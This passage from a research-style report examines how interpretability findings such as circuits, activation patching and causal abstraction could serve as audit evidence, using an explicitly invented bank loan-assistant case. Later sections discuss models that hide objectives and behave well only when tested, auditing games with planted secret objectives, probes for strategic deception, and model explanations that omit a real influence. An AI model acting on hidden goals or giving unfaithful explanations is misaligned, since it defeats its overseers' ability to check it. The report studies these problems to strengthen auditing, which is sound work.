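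These networks are far simpler than a language model. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, so a model that has learned thousands of tasks may have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

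Whether a bank needs to know which of two causal explanations is right depends on how it will use them. If both predict the same recommendation for every possible file, the bank can use either to tell an applicant what would change the result. If they disagree about some files, such as those that include parental leave, the bank has to find out which is right.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits may compute the same thing, so two different circuits are not always rival explanations. Conversely, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), examples of a single task can rely on different mechanisms, which the usual methods may merge into one circuit. A circuit for "declining loans" could therefore mix one mechanism for employment gaps with another for missed payments.

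The circuit also depends on the researcher's choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, which varies with the sample of prompts, the changes made to them and settings such as the threshold for keeping a component. Researchers seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. The bank could gauge this uncertainty by drawing 100 random samples from its test files, allowing files to repeat within a sample, and running the search for important heads on each. A head shortlisted in 95 samples is a much more reliable finding than one shortlisted in 40.

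### Algorithms that fit any network

Causal abstraction seems to be a stricter test. It compares a network with a stated algorithm, but the result depends on how the analyst maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only a linear mapping, such as a rotation of the activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm can fit any network. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that each layer keeps all the information in the input, and that each layer can lead to every possible output. Under these conditions, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

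Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. They tested a simple algorithm for the names task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small neural network as the mapping. The algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly, although those models had learned nothing. The scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new prompts did not expose this failure either. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only after the model had been trained.

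The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but training may not find it. On a different task, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings were not powerful enough. Linear mappings do not fully solve the problem, since some information in a model may not be stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. An analyst can at least repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the score is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

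### Choosing a control

Comparing a causal explanation with a random control is useful, but the test may be too easy to pass. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's view as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the model still used the expert's view internally when it wrote the explanation.

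In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that very accurately predicted which option the expert had named. In all three repetitions, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure with scrambled labels to fit another direction that could not represent the expert's choice. Intervening on this direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the direction representing the expert's choice, but a researcher who used only the random control would have reported a success.

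Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations, because two directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the real and scrambled interventions differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret. If a control fails, the experiment has not established that the model used the expert's view, but the model may still have used it.

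### An ordered check

Before testing a causal explanation, the analyst should write down the claim, the output measure and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the experiment until it supports the claim.

1. **Held-out prompts.** Repeat the intervention on inputs that played no part in choosing the component. This catches findings that depend on one file, though it missed the problems in the MLP and in the untrained models.
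2. **A random or scrambled control.** Apply the same procedure with the relevant information removed, and count only the effect above this control. For a learned direction, also compare the effect with that of copying the whole activation.
3. **A second form of ablation.** Replace the component's output with a different neutral value, to see whether the result depends on the first choice.
4. **The reverse intervention.** If copying an activation in restores the behaviour, test whether copying it out removes the behaviour.
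5. **A prediction that could fail.** Find a case where the proposed mechanism and a plausible rival predict different results.
6. **A stated range of validity.** Name the model version, the kinds of input and the output measure that the tests covered, and report where the result did not hold.

### Applying the check to the bank's head

The bank's first claim is that the head in layer 20 gives the assistant information about how long the applicant was out of work. The table shows invented results for the first five checks of this claim. It lists changes in the logit difference between "decline" and "approve", which was +2.0 with the employment gap and −1.0 without it.

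| Check | Result | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files | Average recovery of 0.42 on 60 new pairs of files | An average near zero |
| Control | Copying the head's output from a file with an unrelated sentence of the same length adds 0.3, compared with 1.8 from the file with the gap | An increase close to 1.8 |
| Second ablation | Replacing the outputs of this head and the one in layer 23 with their averages lowers the difference by 1.5 | Little or no fall |
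| Reverse intervention | Copying this head out lowers the difference by 0.3, and removing both heads lowers it by 1.7 | Little fall even with both removed |
| Prediction | Copying the head's output from a file with seven months of parental leave adds 0.4 | An increase far below 1.8 |

The control lowers the score on the original file. An unrelated sentence would have produced 0.3 of the 1.8 that the patch added, which leaves 1.5 out of 3.0, a recovery of 0.50. The two forms of ablation give similar results, 1.5 and 1.7. Because of self-repair, the reverse intervention supports a claim about the two heads together, but not about this head alone.

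The parental leave result contradicts the bank's interpretation. If the head responded to the length of a gap, seven months of leave should have had about the same effect as seven months of unemployment, but it had little more effect than the unrelated sentence. The head seems to respond to unemployment, so the bank has to drop its claim about length. The bank also needs to test the new interpretation, for example by checking whether a one-month spell of unemployment has nearly the same effect as a seven-month one.

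The bank also has to check that the results from its one-word measure carry over to whole memos. It replaces both heads' outputs with their averages throughout 100 new runs, and the declines fall from 82 to 65 (also invented), a difference of 17 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 29. If the declines had stayed near 82, the heads might have affected the choice of word at one point in a fixed text but had little effect on the assistant's recommendations. The bank should repeat the test with two other heads from the same layers to check whether disrupting any two heads there makes the assistant decline less often.

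None of these results could overturn the earlier finding that deleting the employment gap makes "decline" much less likely, because that finding doesn't depend on which heads are responsible.

The last check is to state which cases the claim covers, and the average recovery of 0.42 is misleading for this purpose. Suppose recovery was about 0.60 in 42 of the 60 new pairs and close to zero in the other 18. The assistant may use a different mechanism to handle those 18 applicants' gaps. Until the bank knows what distinguishes these applicants, it has to test the heads on each new applicant's file before using the heads to explain her memo.

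## Presenting an explanation as audit evidence

The bank now has several test results about the applicant's memo. Its auditor didn't run the tests and may know little about attention heads, but has to decide which results to rely on. Auditors often face this problem with property valuations and pension calculations, so their professional standards already cover technical evidence that someone else has prepared.

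### What auditing standards require

ISA 500 is the international standard on evidence in audits of financial statements. The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion. It defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), defines appropriateness in the same words.

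A report on the bank's assistant would normally follow ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits of accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines evidence in much the same way. It also requires criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' later text, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), says these must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who doesn't expect to obtain the necessary evidence must decline the engagement unless the law requires it.

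No law gives the bank a criterion for a faithful explanation, so the bank has to write one. For example, it could require an explanation to list every item in the file whose removal changes the decline rate by at least 10 percentage points. An auditor can test whether explanations meet this criterion, but also has to judge whether the criterion is fair, since a threshold of 30 points would let the bank leave out much that an applicant would want to know.

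Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement can be an omission. In the bank's prompt test, deleting the employment gap cut declines from 82 to 31 in 100 runs (all figures for the loan case are invented). A memo that gives only low income as the reason would therefore fail the 10-point criterion, even if income also mattered.

An auditor can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance takes more work and ends in a positive opinion. Limited assurance ends in a statement about whether anything came to the auditor's attention that suggests a material misstatement. With 100 runs of each version, the bank's postcode test had only about a 40% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, so a statement that nothing came to light would mean little.

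### Applying these requirements to interventions

In ISA 500, relevance depends on the direction of a test. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts recorded in its books. That check won't reveal debts the company left out, so to find those the auditor looks at unpaid invoices and later payments. Similarly, an auditor can change the applicant's income to test whether the memo's stated reason is real, but this cannot reveal a reason the memo omits. To find one, the auditor has to test the parts of the file that the memo doesn't mention.

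Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source or when the auditor obtains it directly. Asking people questions is rarely enough to rule out a material misstatement, and the memo's stated reason is most like an answer to such a question. Under ISA 500, a larger quantity of evidence may not compensate for poor quality, so it may not help the bank that all 100 memos gave the same reason.

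Auditors can also repeat a procedure independently, which they call reperformance. The bank measured an effect of 51 points for the gap. If the auditor ran each version another 100 times, chance alone could easily give a result from 34 to 68 points. The bank and the auditor should agree on that range beforehand, or they may argue about whether a result of 40 confirms the finding.

The evidence must also be about the system in use. Auditors can rely on evidence from an earlier audit only after determining whether later changes affect its relevance. For the bank, those changes include a new model version, a different system prompt or a revised lending policy.

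| Intervention | What it can support | What a reviewer needs to repeat it | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the file | A fact raises or lowers the decline rate | The stored prompt and black-box access | The result depends on the replacement text and applies only to the files tested |
| Changing retrieved passages | The answer depended on a rule in the policy | The same, plus the stored passages | Passages with the same content can hide each other's effects |
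| Editing the reasoning | The answer depended on a written step | The full reasoning, and a way to continue from an edited version | An unchanged answer has several possible meanings |
| Activation patching | A component carries a difference between two files | The weights, both prompts, and the exact position and measure | Other components may compensate |
| Finding a circuit | A proposed mechanism produces the behaviour | The weights, the search software and every setting | The result depends on the analyst's choices |

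In a financial audit, the bank's interpretability researchers would count as a "management's expert" because the bank relies on their specialist work. The auditor would have to assess their competence and objectivity, understand what they did and judge whether it supports the claim. Under ISA 500, an expert employed by the company is not ordinarily considered more objective than its other employees. An auditor who can't follow a circuit analysis may need to hire a separate expert, whereas almost anyone can read 200 memos and count the declines.

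The standards may soon become stricter. On 5 August 2026, IAASB (2026) published draft revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards. According to a summary by Australia's standard setter, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, where they now only have to consider them. Depending on the circumstances, they would look at accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it, so a folder of patching results would not count until the auditor had, for example, rerun some of them. In its work plan, IAASB (2026) aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to financial periods starting about 18 months after approval, so probably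 not before 2029.

### Whether two analysts would report the same circuit

If the bank presents a circuit as evidence, a second analyst with the same model and software should be able to reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small and the names task. The study varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the method of searching for a circuit
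- what to put in place of a removed connection
- how to alter the prompts for comparison
- how to measure the output
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts.

All the options came from published implementations. There were 18,480 combinations, or specifications, but one of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement that a provider might put in its technical documentation. The main version had nine statements, each combining a location (early, middle or late layers) with a size class.

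The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

$N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. Suppose ten analysts study the bank's assistant, and five attribute its declines to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle layers. There are 90 ways to pick a first and a second analyst. The two agree in 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 of these, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

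Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which described a large circuit centred on the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, at 28.5%, described a small circuit centred on the late layers.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these two statements is a difference in how large a circuit the settings allowed. Judging from the published counts, about two thirds of the specifications behind the most common statement gave circuits of 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model's total. An auditor would quickly notice if one analyst had reported 10 connections and another 10,000.

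Mahale therefore removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. This figure somewhat understates the problem because it includes the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections, whose statements never differed from those of other circuits the same size. Among the smaller circuits, which are the ones a person might be able to read, the full statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections.

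The circuits apparently differed in what they computed as well as in their connections. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and agreement on which prompts the circuits got right was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015. Fixing a single choice for everyone would not solve the problem, because fixing even the most influential one, the output measure, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

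The circuits contain some information about the model, but not enough to make two analysts likely to agree. Statements based on them differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size.

### A test for filing a circuit

Mahale proposes that a provider should file a circuit-based claim only if enough specifications lead to it:

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement, and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement the reviewer will tolerate. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the most common statement would need a share of 95%, 90% and 80%, respectively. The 41.1% is below all three thresholds, and so is the 72.9% for the more common statement in the simplest version of the claim, which had only two possible statements.

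The test is attractive because a regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. The provider would list the defensible settings, cite a source for each and report how far the results agree. But providers could pass by making vaguer claims, or get better agreement by drawing up a narrow list. A claim that passes could also be false, because every method on the list might miss the same backup component.

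Mahale is the study's only author, and it covers one small model and one task. One output measure lost almost none of its specifications, while the other three lost 63% to 78%, so over half of the remaining specifications used that one measure. The flip rate also weights every specification equally, whereas real analysts share habits and would probably agree more often. Mahale calls the result a lower bound because the grid left out at least one defensible method, but adding methods that favour the most common statement would reduce the flip rate. A replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, was planned in detail but had not started when the paper appeared on 12 August 2026.

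The wording of Annex IV does not prevent a bank from using a circuit to describe its system's general logic. On this evidence, though, the bank should do so only if it shows that the description still holds under a reasonable change of settings.

The bank can apply the same test to its prompt experiment. Suppose it tries three ways of removing the gap, two ways of sorting the memos (by a person or by a classifier), two ways of counting ambiguous memos and two orders for presenting the file. That makes 24 specifications. If the gap raises the decline rate by at least 10 points in 23 of them, the claim has a share of 96% and passes at the strictest tolerance.

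### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

Tests on prompts are easier to repeat, but they cannot check some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly assume evidence that independent verifiers cannot obtain. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed for that evidence and the access outside evaluators routinely get. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. None of the seven cases they discuss in detail gave evaluators enough access to check every kind of claim.

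Their main argument is about hidden objectives. If a model behaves well only while someone is testing it, its test results will look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two. They sort claims accordingly:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Does the reviewer need evidence from inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias or robustness stays within certain limits | Yes | No |
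| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

Most of the claims the bank wants to make belong in the first row, since it can measure the effect of postcodes on a sample of files and report a limit. But the division is less clean than the table suggests, because "The assistant never uses postcodes" is also a claim about absence, which no sample of files can prove. Internal evidence would not prove it either, since a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They also checked only four of the 21 frameworks against the original text, which weakens their survey but not the argument about hidden objectives.

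They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a testable claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal statistics, the developer would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- A linear probe that recognises the relevant requests. Given one relevant and one irrelevant request, it should score the relevant one higher at least 95% of the time.
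- A patching experiment that identifies components whose removal lowers the refusal rate, by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat each test on sealed hardware, within a fixed computing budget of perhaps one day on an H100 processor, and publish the result even if the repeat failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is already feasible for probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for full patching on models of 405 billion or more.

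Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it risks replacing one kind of weak evidence with another. They answer that agreement between three kinds of evidence is worth more than any one of them, which is true if the three fail for different reasons. But a patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, and Mahale's results suggest that the components patching identifies may depend on the settings. A threshold of 1.5 standard deviations doesn't address either problem. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial fails, governments should stop asking developers to substantiate such broad claims.

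### Auditing games

The best argument for looking inside a model comes from auditing games. One group of researchers trains a model to pursue a secret objective, and other teams investigate the model without being told the objective. In a 2025 game, teams with access to the model found the planted objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that had no access to the data. This comparison supports giving auditors more than a text interface, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because access to the data may have made much of the difference.

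Seth and Sankarapu also cite a test of linear probes on models that strategically concealed information. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those are very good results, but their value to an auditor depends on how common deception is. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 memos were deceptive, probes this accurate would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 100, so someone would have to investigate roughly 110 memos to find the 10.

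In both cases, the researchers knew what was there to find, so they could tell whether the auditors had succeeded. An auditor of a real system has no known answer to check against. Finding a hidden objective would be strong evidence, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that none exists, unless the same team had previously found similar objectives in games of comparable difficulty.

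### Reviewing findings after publication

The bank's auditor may also need to know whether other researchers still trust the methods the bank used, which peer review alone cannot show. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Someone who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

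Lan and colleagues propose continuous review, in which researchers keep adding to the record of a finding after it is published. A shared platform would collect failed replications, criticisms and partial results, which are now scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. Researchers would turn the lessons into guidelines, such as reporting negative cases and running every method on a random model. A tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

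The record of which claims depend on which methods would be the most useful part to an auditor. Suppose the bank's report relies on attribution patching, and a later paper shows that this method badly underestimates the effects of certain components. The auditor could use the record to find every claim in the report that needs another look, instead of relying on someone at the bank to have read the new paper.

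This is still only a proposal. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs active participants and warn against trusting the guidelines before anyone has tested them in practice. They also don't want a checklist to be treated as a certificate of quality. A bank could follow every guideline and still misinterpret what an attention head does.

### Building a model for audit

An audit would be easier if the model computed its answer in steps that people could read and change. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues for models that have such steps, or checkpoints, and combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Each checkpoint must have a meaning that people understand without a separate tool, and the rest of the computation must depend on it. In Yang's example, a model that handles refund requests has a checkpoint for the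 refund amount, which the company can inspect and correct.

The bank's assistant could have checkpoints for the length of the gap, the policy's limit and whether the gap exceeds it. An auditor could change "7 months" to "5 months" and see whether the recommendation changed, without searching 672 attention heads. A model's recommendation may not depend on its written reasoning, even though that reasoning looks similar to these checkpoints.

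Even with checkpoints, the auditor would have to change the postcode and count the declines. The part of the network that fills in the checkpoints would remain opaque, so the postcode could still influence a checkpoint such as "employment stability: low". Yang's definition requires the output to depend on the checkpoints, but it doesn't rule out information reaching the output by another route.

According to Yang, making every direction readable would also limit a model's capability. The model would have to give up superposition, so the number of concepts it can represent would grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yang would therefore make only selected steps readable. Someone also has to decide in advance what these checkpoints can express. If there is no entry for caring for a relative, the assistant may lose a fact that would have helped the applicant.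 Most existing models of this type work in a single narrow field. Cyc, a project to write down general knowledge as symbols, began in the 1980s but has not achieved the breadth of a language model. Yang reports no experiments, so the paper does not show how much accuracy a bank would lose.

Lending is narrow and already has written rules, so the bank could try a modest version now. A language model would extract the facts from the file, an ordinary program would apply the policy, and the language model would draft the memo from the program's result. The bank would lose some flexibility, but the reason for each recommendation would be on record. The language model could still make errors when extracting the facts, but a reviewer could check them against the file.

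### The loan case as an audit file

The first page of the bank's file identifies the system by its model version, serving software, system prompt, sampling settings and policy edition. It also gives the criterion (here the 10-point threshold), the range in which a repeat of each test would count as agreement, and the names of the people who ran the tests. The results follow, with 100 runs of each version and 95% confidence intervals:

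| Claim | Evidence | Effect and uncertainty | What the bank must leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| On this file, the employment gap makes "decline" much more likely | Deleting the gap cut declines from 82 to 31 | 51 points (38 to 61) | That the gap caused the particular memo the officer read |
| Income also matters | Raising the income cut declines from 82 to 60 | 22 points (9 to 34) | That low income was the only reason, or the main one |
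| The policy passages matter | Removing both cut declines from 82 to 40 | 42 points (29 to 53) | Which of the two passages the assistant relied on |
| The test detected no effect of the postcode | Deleting it changed declines from 82 to 79 | 3 points (−8 to 14) | That the postcode played no part |
| Two attention heads contribute to the declines | Replacing their outputs with averages cut declines from 82 to 65 | 17 points (5 to 29) | That the heads measure the length of the gap, or that they matter for every applicant |

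The first three effects add up to 115 points, so they are not shares of responsibility. The last row needs a note that the bank hasn't yet run the control with two other heads from the same layers.

Under ISA 500, audit evidence includes information that contradicts the company's claims. The file therefore also contains the parental leave experiment, which refuted the bank's first idea about what one of the heads does, and the 18 files on which copying that head's output had almost no effect. It has to include the memo too, although the memo's stated reason conflicts with the prompt test. When evidence conflicts like this, the auditor has to decide what further work would resolve the matter. For example, the auditor could check whether other memos that cite only low income also omit a large influence.

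The file covers the assistant's recommendation, but the loan officer made the decision, so the bank has to ask her for her reasons and compare them with the record of what she opened and read. The bank could then write to the applicant that the recommendation depended strongly on the gap in her employment and also on her income, and that the bank's tests were too small to settle whether her postcode had an effect.

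The bank could narrow down that last question with little extra work. If it ran each version about 250 times and found the same 3-point difference, the interval would be about −4 to 10 points. The bank could then report that any effect of the postcode on this file was probably no larger than the bank's own threshold.
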